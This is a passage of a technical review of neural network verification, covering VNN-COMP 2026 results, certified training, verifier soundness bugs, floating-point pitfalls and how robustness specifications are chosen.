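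| Verifier | Score | Counterexamples | Proofs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
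| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, gives an idea of how many need sophisticated methods. It runs an attack, then tries bound propagation without any splitting, and answers "unknown" if both fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

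Vibecheck came second in both tracks, and AI wrote most of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques with a possibly new branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. The same group's older verifier, nnenum, runs without a graphics processor and came eleventh.

### From 300 neurons to GPT-2

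The smallest well-known networks in the competition are the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. The largest is VGGNet16, with 138 million parameters. Some of the regions for VGGNet16 let only a few pixels change, which leaves most neurons stable, so its inclusion doesn't mean that verifiers can prove ordinary robustness regions for networks of that size.

The competition also includes two vision transformers, but they have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size. They multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so fixing which units are on does not make them linear.

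Memory is another limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* points out that standard bound-propagation programs must keep all the weights and linear-bound coefficients on a single GPU. The paper adapts two methods from large-model training to split this data across several GPUs.

A few researchers have nevertheless tried checking language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and tries to prove that its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same throughout a region around one input. The model scores 50,257 possible tokens, which is too many to bound precisely, so the method computes tight bounds for a limited number of them and a coarser bound for the rest. The experiments covered 50 inputs at each radius. A successful proof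 covers only one token of an answer that may contain hundreds.

The tight bounds use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by adding a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also verifies language models with zonotopes, using the verifier CORA. It uses incomplete methods because complete ones don't scale. Ladner and colleagues cite another 2026 attempt, ZonoGPT, by the developers of NeuralSAT.

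### What larger regions cost

Researchers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. In certified training, a program computes guaranteed bounds on the margins around each training example and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the whole region safe.

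The figures below come from the 1,000-second runs of α,β-CROWN that Konstantin Kaulen used to select instances for the competition. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest certified accuracy a perfect verifier could have reached.

| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
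| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

For the normal CIFAR-10 networks, quadrupling the radius to 8/255 lowers standard accuracy by 26 percentage points and certified accuracy by 31. These losses are mostly due to the limits of current training methods rather than the verifier, which timed out less often at the larger radius. Even if every undecided region at 8/255 were safe, certified accuracy would rise only to 36.8%. For about a fifth of the test images, the network gives the right answer but the region contains a counterexample.

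At 2/255, slow verification matters more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true share of safe regions could be between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with 66.0% to 72.6% for the normal network. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which network is more robust.

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. They used about 830 hours of running time without giving an answer.

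### Tuning and random seeds

Certified training has many settings, and changing them usually raises either standard or certified accuracy and lowers the other. Researchers have mostly published one setting per method, so comparisons between methods depend on which trade-off they chose. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched 300 settings per method on each benchmark and kept those that no other setting beat on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other.

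In nearly all cases, this search found settings that beat the published ones. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained almost 6 points of standard accuracy over the best earlier result at 2/255. At 8/255, simple training with interval bounds, a method from 2018, is still among the best if standard accuracy matters. Kaulen and his co-authors conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the same test images used for the final score. When they chose settings on separate images, every method did worse on the test set. Some of that drop may have come from having fewer training images.

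The share of regions that can be proved safe also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed. They stopped training each network at 99.4% test accuracy, and the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points. At a radius of 0.007, however, α,β-CROWN proved an average of 54.3% of 100 regions safe, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

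On photographs of Mars that may show frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these numbers with the improvements in certified robustness that 11 papers claimed. The largest was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

This comparison is not quite fair. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, without certified training, and used radii at which proofs start to fail. The average share of proved regions fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network that is slightly less robust than another can score far lower. Timeouts also counted against a network, although some of the undecided regions may have been safe. Networks built by certified training might vary less, but results from one network per method cannot show this.

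Picking the network whose random seed gave the best result may not help either. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's results on the two. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, but on the Mars images the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31.

### Bugs that go unnoticed

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but tools usually report a proof only as the word "unsatisfiable". The competition counts such an answer as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the results table may leave out many false proofs. The table also counts invalid or missing counterexamples. For example, Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples for submission.

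A tool can have a low error count even if its verdicts are unsound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers "unsatisfiable" if even the ones it finds satisfy the specification. This is a form of testing, and its developer calls these answers unsound. SobolBox gave 204 "unsatisfiable" answers, but only two of its answers of any kind were counted as wrong.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more serious case from the 2023 competition, in which the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

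To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues built networks with hidden counterexamples. They drew random inputs and, for half of them, chose a point near the edge of the region around the input as a counterexample. They trained each network to misclassify these counterexamples but correctly classify every nearby input that an attack could find. In 26 small networks, 206 of the counterexamples stayed hidden even from attacks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. A verifier that reports any of the specifications violated by these 206 counterexamples as proved must have a bug.

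Three verifiers failed the test. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, which replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their averages. Both tools relied on the same software library, which wrongly treated the distance between blocks as always equal to their width. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, since they often gave the same wrong answer. The library's developers have fixed the mistake. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly reported 19 of 20 false specifications for vision transformers as proved.

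Benchmarks with known answers have since entered the competition. According to the VNN-COMP 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, every SoundnessBench instance that year had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. SAT ReLU tests for errors in both directions, using 50 logic formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. The organisers did not use the known answers for scoring in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues say they will explore this.

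### Counterexamples within a tolerance

A correct verifier can be judged wrong when the rules allow for rounding error. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by up to a small, fixed tolerance. The toy network with scores $\max(0,x_1+x_2)+0.1$ for A and $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ for B is safe around (1, 0.5) for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.55. With $\varepsilon=0.54999$, the lowest margin in the region is 0.00002, so a verifier can correctly prove it safe. But if a tolerance enlarges the region by letting $x_2$ fall 0.0001 below its limit, the margin can drop to $-0.00018$, and another verifier can return that point as a counterexample to a true specification.

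The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violates the postcondition without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the input gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof lose nothing.

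In the toy example, if one tool proved the specification and another returned the input (1, −0.04999), where the margin is 0.00002, both would get 10 points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds its results, so a borderline input could get a different verdict on another computer.

### Real numbers and floating point

Many verifiers ignore rounding in the network's own arithmetic, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so the order of operations can change a sum. Adding 512 ones, then $2^{24}$, and then subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 512. If the sum instead starts with $2^{24}$ and the ones are added one at a time, the total stays at $2^{24}$, and subtracting $2^{24}$ gives 0.

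In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity used such sums to build backdoors into an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The network works normally when the sum takes one value, but a different value makes it change its answers, and accuracy falls to 0.11%. On a graphics processor, one version worked normally when given ten images at a time but failed when given one.

Careful verifiers round lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the limits contain the exact real-number result. However, these limits follow one order of operations. In the example, limits computed in the order that gives 512 do not include 0. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations caught the easiest backdoor but missed both the one that depends on numerical precision and the one built from 512 ones. None of the eight software and hardware set-ups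 they tried triggered the backdoor with 512 ones, but a guarantee for all set-ups would have to cover it.

These attacks need somebody to tamper with the network. For networks that nobody has tampered with, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives more reassuring evidence. Murray studied a program that accepts an input $x$ if, for every rival class, the margin $m(x)$ satisfies

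$$m(x)>L\,\varepsilon,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the margin can change with L2 distance. The program calculates with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it. Even so, Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no certified test image with a nearby image that the network classified differently.

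Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In single precision, the large numbers cause rounding errors that can exceed the margins. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.33%, but 24 of the certificates were false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

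To remedy this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region and requires a correspondingly larger margin. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the experiments had refuted, and it lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is unverified Python code.

Tools can also verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 programs with known answers for testing these tools, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Le and Cao cite a 3% rate of wrong verdicts among the tools tested on these programs.

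### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits. The proof is a tree of cases, and each branch ends with a list of weights that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction.

For the toy network with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the tree has two branches. Where the second unit is on, the margin is $m=2x_2+0.1$. Every point in the region has $x_2\ge0$, and a counterexample would need $m\le0$. Doubling $x_2\ge0$ and substituting gives $m\ge0.1$, which contradicts $m\le0$. The other branch works the same way, using the lower limits on $x_1$ and $x_2$. The verifier must find the branches and the weights on the inequalities, but the checker only multiplies and adds. If a rounding error led the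 verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

Such proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing intermediate results that the final argument doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The checker may also have bugs, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents one with a formally verified core, though the added reliability makes large proofs harder to check.

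VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. Checking a proof would expose errors in the verifier, but it would not stop the backdoors of Szász and colleagues, because the proof still describes the network in real-number arithmetic.

It also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore recommend specification languages with types. In Vehicle, for example, a type can include the dimensions of an image, so the software can reject a mismatch with the network before any verifier runs. They also want a single specification to produce both the training objective and the verification query, because researchers have found that the two can differ even for simple robustness.

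The network file can also introduce errors. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that verifiers usually read an exported copy of the trained network, whose meaning can depend on the software and its version. To address this, it defines networks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

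## Why have hand-drawn regions been the standard?

Researchers draw regions by hand for several reasons. Some are reasons to think a region fairly describes what somebody wants from a network, while others only make the region convenient for testing verifiers.

### Perception has no complete specification

In 2018 Seshia and colleagues called a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write when a network imitates human perception. Geng and colleagues consider writing one no easier than programming a solution by hand.

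This explains why people settle for partial specifications, but not why they settle for neighbourhoods. An engineer could instead start from a requirement on the whole car and work out what the camera network has to do. Seshia and colleagues tried this in earlier work and got constraints on the network's inputs, which they describe as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. Semantic invariance is another option, but people usually have to define it separately for each application.

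The lack of a complete specification therefore supports the region as a statement of what is wanted, but only as a fallback.

### The label is free, but the radius is not

A neighbourhood takes its label from the example at its centre. Since the test images are already labelled, a script can turn 10,000 of them into 10,000 specifications without consulting anyone. This allows much larger benchmarks. In the 2026 figures of Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has ten specifications, while those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 200 each. Even that number was limited by time rather than by a shortage of expert knowledge, because 200 instances with a timeout of 100 seconds take up to 5.6 hours, and the competition allows six hours per benchmark.

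The strongest reason to treat the neighbourhood as a statement of what people want is that hardly anybody would want a network to relabel a stop sign when no pixel has changed by more than one brightness level. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, also explains that people verify local robustness more often than global robustness because it is easier to specify.

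The example supplies the label, but someone still has to judge that every input within $\varepsilon$ deserves it. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image and a cropped version of it should count as similar, and whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should. They consider similarity very hard to define formally, and use L-infinity distance because it is common in the field. Cropping a photograph can move every edge in it, so the cropped version may be as far from the original in L-infinity distance as a picture of something else.

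### Boxes suit the verifiers

Bound propagation is particularly simple over a box. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses boxes partly because current verifiers handle them efficiently and partly because they can express many practical requirements. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses them because they are simple, common and easy for people to read. Both papers' methods generate specifications automatically, so the preference for boxes does not depend on drawing them by hand.

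The limits of verifiers can also change what people verify. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) checked networks that make decisions inside computer systems. They recommended linear and piecewise linear constraints because almost all verifiers accepted nothing else. One of their networks used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function, but the verifier needed ReLU units. They replaced the hyperbolic tangents with ReLUs and retrained the network, so they verified a variant of the published one. In another network, some inputs depended on each other nonlinearly, such as a download's duration and speed. Verifiers have trouble with such dependencies, so the team chose queries that fixed one of the linked inputs.

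People who need a different kind of condition can often build it into the network. The power-grid benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe involves sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express. The benchmark's proposers therefore added layers that compute how much a prediction violates each constraint, and put an ordinary limit on the result. For the taxiing aircraft in LinearizeNN, the permitted outputs depend on the input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output.

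Efficiency thus explains why boxes are popular, but it doesn't show that anybody wants a box-shaped guarantee. It also isn't a reason to centre the box on a data point, since the ACAS Xu regions are boxes that aren't centred on data points. Efficiency therefore justifies robustness regions only as a convenient test problem.

### Attack research came first

Researchers studying adversarial attacks had already asked how small a harmful change to an input could be. Fixing a radius turns that question into a specification. Geng and colleagues cite verification papers from 2017 to 2021, including *Reluplex*, that check robustness to adversarial changes, usually measured in L-infinity distance.

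In the vision-transformer benchmark, attack research supplied the training method and part of the image selection procedure, as well as the distance and the kind of region. The α,β-CROWN team trained two networks mainly on attacked images, one at a radius of 2/255 and the other at 1/255, and set the regions for both at 1/255. The team also used an attack to filter the images, as it had in its 2022 benchmark.

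If somebody can tamper with the pixel values that reach a network, its owner has good reason to want this guarantee, although a real attacker need not stay within $\varepsilon$. Without such an attacker, the case is weaker. Seshia and colleagues question the relevance of attacks whose effect on the whole system is unclear, because some misclassifications matter more than others. For example, a car must brake for both vans and lorries, so confusing the two may do no harm, but it still violates a robustness region that requires the label "van".

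### Shared benchmarks kept the format in place

Researchers can compare verifiers only if they run them on the same problems. VNN-COMP has required the ONNX and VNN-LIB file formats since 2021, and by early 2025 more than a dozen verifiers supported them, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. They call the resulting statements "properties" because they think "specifications" would imply a sufficiently general language for writing them.

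Once a benchmark exists, reusing it takes little work. In the 2026 competition, 15 of the 24 main-track benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names.

VNN-LIB 2.0 gives a first indication of how much the old format had limited what people could specify. Four benchmarks in 2026 came only in the new version. Two are variants of ACAS Xu, one for monotonicity and one that, judging by its name, compares networks of the same structure. The other two concern a nonlinear cruise-control problem and a network with several kinds of input. Together, the four supplied 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. All four went into the extended track because fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include them in the main track. Every main-track benchmark still also came in version 1.0. The old format had apparently kept out some kinds of specification, but one year with a better format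 has not changed what most teams work on.

Researchers have good reason to keep a problem fixed, because it lets them compare results. That reason would be just as good if the problem had no practical meaning, so it justifies using the region only as a test.

### Inputs with a physical meaning

When each input is a quantity such as a distance or a speed, an expert can state limits directly, as Katz and colleagues did for ACAS Xu. ISO/IEC also use air traffic collision avoidance as an example, writing that people can specify global properties by defining the valid values of each input, which is harder when individual inputs have no meaning of their own. This is a strong argument for writing specifications by hand to state what is wanted, but the boxes it supports describe a kind of situation and need no reference input.

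Even with physical inputs, only part of a specification may come from expert knowledge. In the power-grid benchmark, the postconditions are requirements that engineers already have:

- the net power at each node must equal the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it;
- the flow on each line must stay within its limits;
- so must the output of each generator;
- so must the voltage.

The network may violate these constraints only within a tolerance. The precondition is a neighbourhood of a known pattern of electricity demand. The proposers acknowledge that changing demand this way does not exactly follow physical laws, and they chose the size of the changes based on difficulty.

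### Rules for video streaming and congestion control

A specification needs a known right output as well as limits on the inputs. In computer systems, networks often have a few meaningful inputs that experts selected, so the networks can be small. Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, has 48 neurons. Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of a streamed video, has 384. But these networks have no labelled examples that show the right output. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that it is difficult to call any resolution incorrect, given the state of the connection and the amount of video already downloaded.

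Eliyahu and colleagues therefore wrote rules for situations where they thought the right behaviour was obvious. Pensieve downloads video in four-second chunks. Under one rule, if chunks keep arriving faster than they play, "the DNN [deep neural network] should eventually not choose the worst resolution". The network violates this rule if it picks the lowest resolution for several steps in a row while, at every step, at least four seconds of video are waiting to play and past chunks each took less than four seconds to download.

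Because the rule covers a sequence of decisions, the team joined several copies of the network into one larger network and gave it to the verifier Marabou. Marabou found violations for every length from two to eight steps. In the longest violation, the network streamed all but the first chunk of a 36-second video at the lowest resolution. The opposite rule, against persistently choosing a higher resolution on a very poor connection, had no violation at any of these lengths. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect this is because training penalized Pensieve heavily for interruptions.

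The streaming rule's precondition is too broad, even though the rule looks uncontroversial. Suppose each chunk takes 3.9 seconds to download at the lowest resolution and four seconds of video are buffered. The precondition holds, but a chunk twice as large would take 7.8 seconds, so the video would stop. Staying at the lowest resolution is then sensible, yet the rule counts it as a violation. The results are still informative, because Eliyahu and colleagues judged that a higher resolution was the better choice in the violations they found.

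Their four rules for Aurora set numerical limits. Aurora receives 30 numbers, three measurements from each of the last ten steps. All four rules require the latency (the delay of the data) to be at most 1% above the lowest value seen so far, and the measure of its change to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. They differ in how many data packets are lost and in what the network must do.

| Packets sent per packet delivered | Requirement | Result |
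|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | Eventually change the sending rate | No violation found in up to 10 steps |
| 1 (no loss) | Eventually raise the rate | Violated |
| At least 2 | Lower the rate immediately | Violated |
| At least 2 | Eventually lower the rate | No violation in up to 8 steps; timeouts at 9 and 10 |

Aurora violates the second rule when it keeps lowering its rate on an excellent connection until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. In checks during training, the two rules that held for the finished network already held after the first of seven episodes, and the other two never held.

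These specifications express something that a user of the system would want, but Eliyahu and colleagues themselves call the choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". For example, if the lowest latency so far is 50 milliseconds, the rules apply only up to 50.5 milliseconds. The two rules for a connection without loss thus cover a tiny box around an ideal connection, much like a robustness region centred on an invented input. Chaudhary and colleagues criticise these rules for covering only extreme cases.

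In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues wrote specifications for six applications of this kind, borrowing some from earlier verification work. They call these specifications "subjective to our understanding of the applications" and classify many as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". They see the design of good specifications for such systems as an open question. They also note that a violation doesn't show the original system is unsafe, because they retrained the networks for the benchmark.

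The six vary a lot in how subjective they are. One network predicts where a database has stored a record. The database contains the true position of every key, so a program can fill in the correct answers for the benchmark's roughly 150,000 pairs of input and output ranges. Only the permitted error has to be chosen. A scheduler must not start a job that needs the output of an unfinished one, because the job couldn't run. The rules for streaming and congestion control, however, depend on someone's idea of "good" and "bad" conditions. For instance, Lin and colleagues require that a better connection never lead to a lower resolution. This rule doesn't specify the right resolution, but someone still has to decide which connection is better.

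### Ordinary software also began with hand-written specifications

People have written preconditions and postconditions for ordinary programs by hand since at least 1969, when Tony Hoare published the method that Chaudhary and colleagues follow. The earliest work that Jin and colleagues cite on specification mining, which means inferring specifications automatically, is by Ammons and colleagues in 2002, 33 years after Hoare. The corresponding gap for neural networks is only five years, from *Reluplex* in 2017 to 2022, when Geng and colleagues proposed mining specifications from a network's neurons.

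It is therefore normal to start with hand-written specifications, but the reasons for moving beyond them differ between programs and neural networks. Ammons and colleagues watched running programs and inferred rules for how programs should use a library, assuming that programs in regular use mostly use it correctly. A programmer who knows the library could have written such rules and can judge whether an inferred one is right, so mining them mainly saves labour. For a stop-sign detector, labour is not the main obstacle, and a mined condition on thousands of pixel values would be hard for anyone to judge.

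Video streaming falls somewhere between the two. Its inputs are readable, and engineers had working algorithms for it before they tried neural networks, so later researchers could look to those algorithms for the missing answers.

### What ISO/IEC and the aviation regulator ask for

The 2023 standard 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess robustness. It uses "stability" to mean that the output stays the same while the inputs vary over some domain. A stability criterion must define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. A fair comparison of two networks must use the same task, domain and objective for both.

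The clauses on stability do not prescribe a distance or a radius. In one of the standard's examples of a local property, a picture of a car must keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees, and the set of rotated pictures is not an L-infinity ball. ISO/IEC also point out that a stability criterion depends on already knowing the expected output, whether from the developer, a simulation or a solver. They recommend such criteria for classification, but this dependence makes them difficult to use for a system like Pensieve. The standard has not changed since its publication in August 2023, and BSI, the British standards body, lists that edition as current.

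In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published a report on the ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) project. Their main finding was that formal methods can help meet certain certification objectives by checking a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use these estimates on the ground, so errors are less dangerous than they would be in flight control. EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods tools still need to scale better. The report isn't a regulation and doesn't recommend a specific method or tool.

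In slides on the project, Cofer (2023) presented formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", meaning a way for a manufacturer to show that it meets an objective. Cofer also connected robustness with inputs near the edge of the system's intended operating conditions, and compared this to the abnormal-input tests that aviation software already has to pass. A small ball around an ordinary test example may be far from that edge.

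EASA's page still lists the April 2023 version as the one to cite. The work continued in MLEAP, a separate project on approving machine-learning applications. Its test cases included ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection for maintenance. EASA says it included MLEAP's first findings in the second issue of its AI guidance, and that the project's final report is meant to support its work on binding rules.

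## What do hand-drawn regions miss or get wrong?

A network can pass every check on its robustness regions and still fail in use, because the images it receives later may lie outside all the regions. People may also disagree with the label a region requires for some of the images inside it. Some violations do not affect the car or other system that relies on the network.

### Regions that contain no new images

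Geng and colleagues call the usual practice "data as specification", because only labelled examples and their neighbourhoods define correct behaviour. To see how much this specification covers, they computed the L-infinity distance between every two MNIST images with the same label. In every class, even the two closest images were much more than 0.05 apart. The largest radius in the 2021 competition was 0.05, so a region of that size around one image contains no other image of the same digit. Geng and colleagues put the share of test images that can be verified using neighbourhoods of training images at 0%.

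The result depends heavily on the choice of distance. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so if one person's pen stroke covers a single pixel that another's misses, the two images are almost 1 apart in L-infinity distance, even if they look alike.

Larger regions don't solve the problem. In one example, Geng and colleagues took a test image of a 1 and found the closest training image. There were counterexamples for three different wrong digits within 0.2 of that training image, and the test image was much further away, so no verifier could have proved a region large enough to reach it. A more robust network might allow larger regions, but one limit applies to every network. At a radius of 0.5, the region around any image contains the grey image in which every pixel is 0.5, and no network can give that image ten different labels.

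Geng and colleagues call such a specification "overfitted". An overfitted model matches its training examples but does badly on new ones. Similarly, proofs about regions around training images don't show how the network behaves elsewhere. To address this, they define regions according to which neurons are on and off.

The proofs can still be used to estimate what share of new images are safe. If a verifier proves 66% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images safe, then about 66% of new images from the same source should have safe regions too, give or take a percentage point. But this is an ordinary statistical estimate, and it doesn't identify which new images are safe.

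### Checking each input as it arrives

A user could avoid the coverage problem by drawing a region around each new input at run time. But nobody has labelled the new input, so the specification can only require that the network's prediction stay the same throughout the region. A run-time proof can therefore succeed even if that prediction is wrong, as it would for the toy network around (0.7, 0.8).

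Such a proof does protect against tampering. Suppose somebody alters an image by at most $\varepsilon$ before it reaches the network. If the verifier proves that the prediction is constant within $\varepsilon$ of the altered image, the original also lies in that region, so the alteration did not change the label. If nobody tampered with the image and the network misclassifies it, the proof does not reveal the error.

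Verification time is another obstacle. Kaulen allowed α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image, but a car's camera captures several images a second. Bound propagation without splitting is much faster but proves far fewer regions. The system also needs a fallback for images without a proof. With the normal CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, at least a fifth of the test images would be classified correctly but lack a proof.

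Robustness regions can also be defended as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good network. A counterexample then reveals a defect, while a proof only rules out one kind of defect near one image. This answers the coverage objection, since a necessary condition need not cover everything. But it assumes that every image in the region should have the required label. If even one should not, a perfect classifier would violate the specification.

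### Images that people relabel

Two papers by the same five researchers tested that assumption on MNIST. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) searched inside a region for images that people label differently from the original but the network labels the same. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples. In an ordinary adversarial example, the network's answer changes when it should stay the same.

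For example, suppose a program turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before a network sees the image. On MNIST this makes the network very robust, because most pixels are near 0 or 1 and a change of 0.4 rarely pushes one across the threshold. But somebody can add grey strokes of brightness 0.4 to a 1 until people read it as a 4. The program erases the new strokes, so the network still classifies the image as a 1.

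*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to larger changes and to a network with certified robustness. Given a test image, its program searched the training images of other digits for a similar one. The program could rotate the training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. It then changed the value of every pixel in the test image by at most $\varepsilon$, towards the value in the chosen training image. For L0 distance, a second version copied into the test image only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter for the digit's identity.

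One of the researchers also made examples by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Permitted change | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| L0, 25 pixels at the median | program | 55% |
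| L-infinity, 0.3 | program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Some of these figures may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues also report that people kept the original label for 34 of the 100 L0 images and reached no agreement on 18. Adding the 55 reported successes gives 107, more than the number of images. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes for L0 and 14 for L-infinity at 0.3, although its table already has 55% and 21%. The lower figures would not change the conclusion, because the alterations still succeeded on many images. All the people agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

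The certified network came from Zhang and colleagues, who had proved that for 87% of the test images, it gives the correct test label to every input within a radius of 0.4. On the 100 images that the program altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proofs suggested it would, but it agreed with the people's labels on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the people's labels on 12%, little better than guessing among ten digits.

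These percentages don't measure how often such errors would occur in practice, because somebody chose the changes in order to cause them. They can still reveal errors in the specifications. At a radius of 0.4, a person could turn 88% of 50 randomly chosen test images into a different digit. If those 50 images were typical, the region contains an image with another label for about 88% of the test set. The network has a certificate for 87% of the test set, so at least 75% of test images must then belong to both groups. For those images, the certificate guarantees that the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the region.

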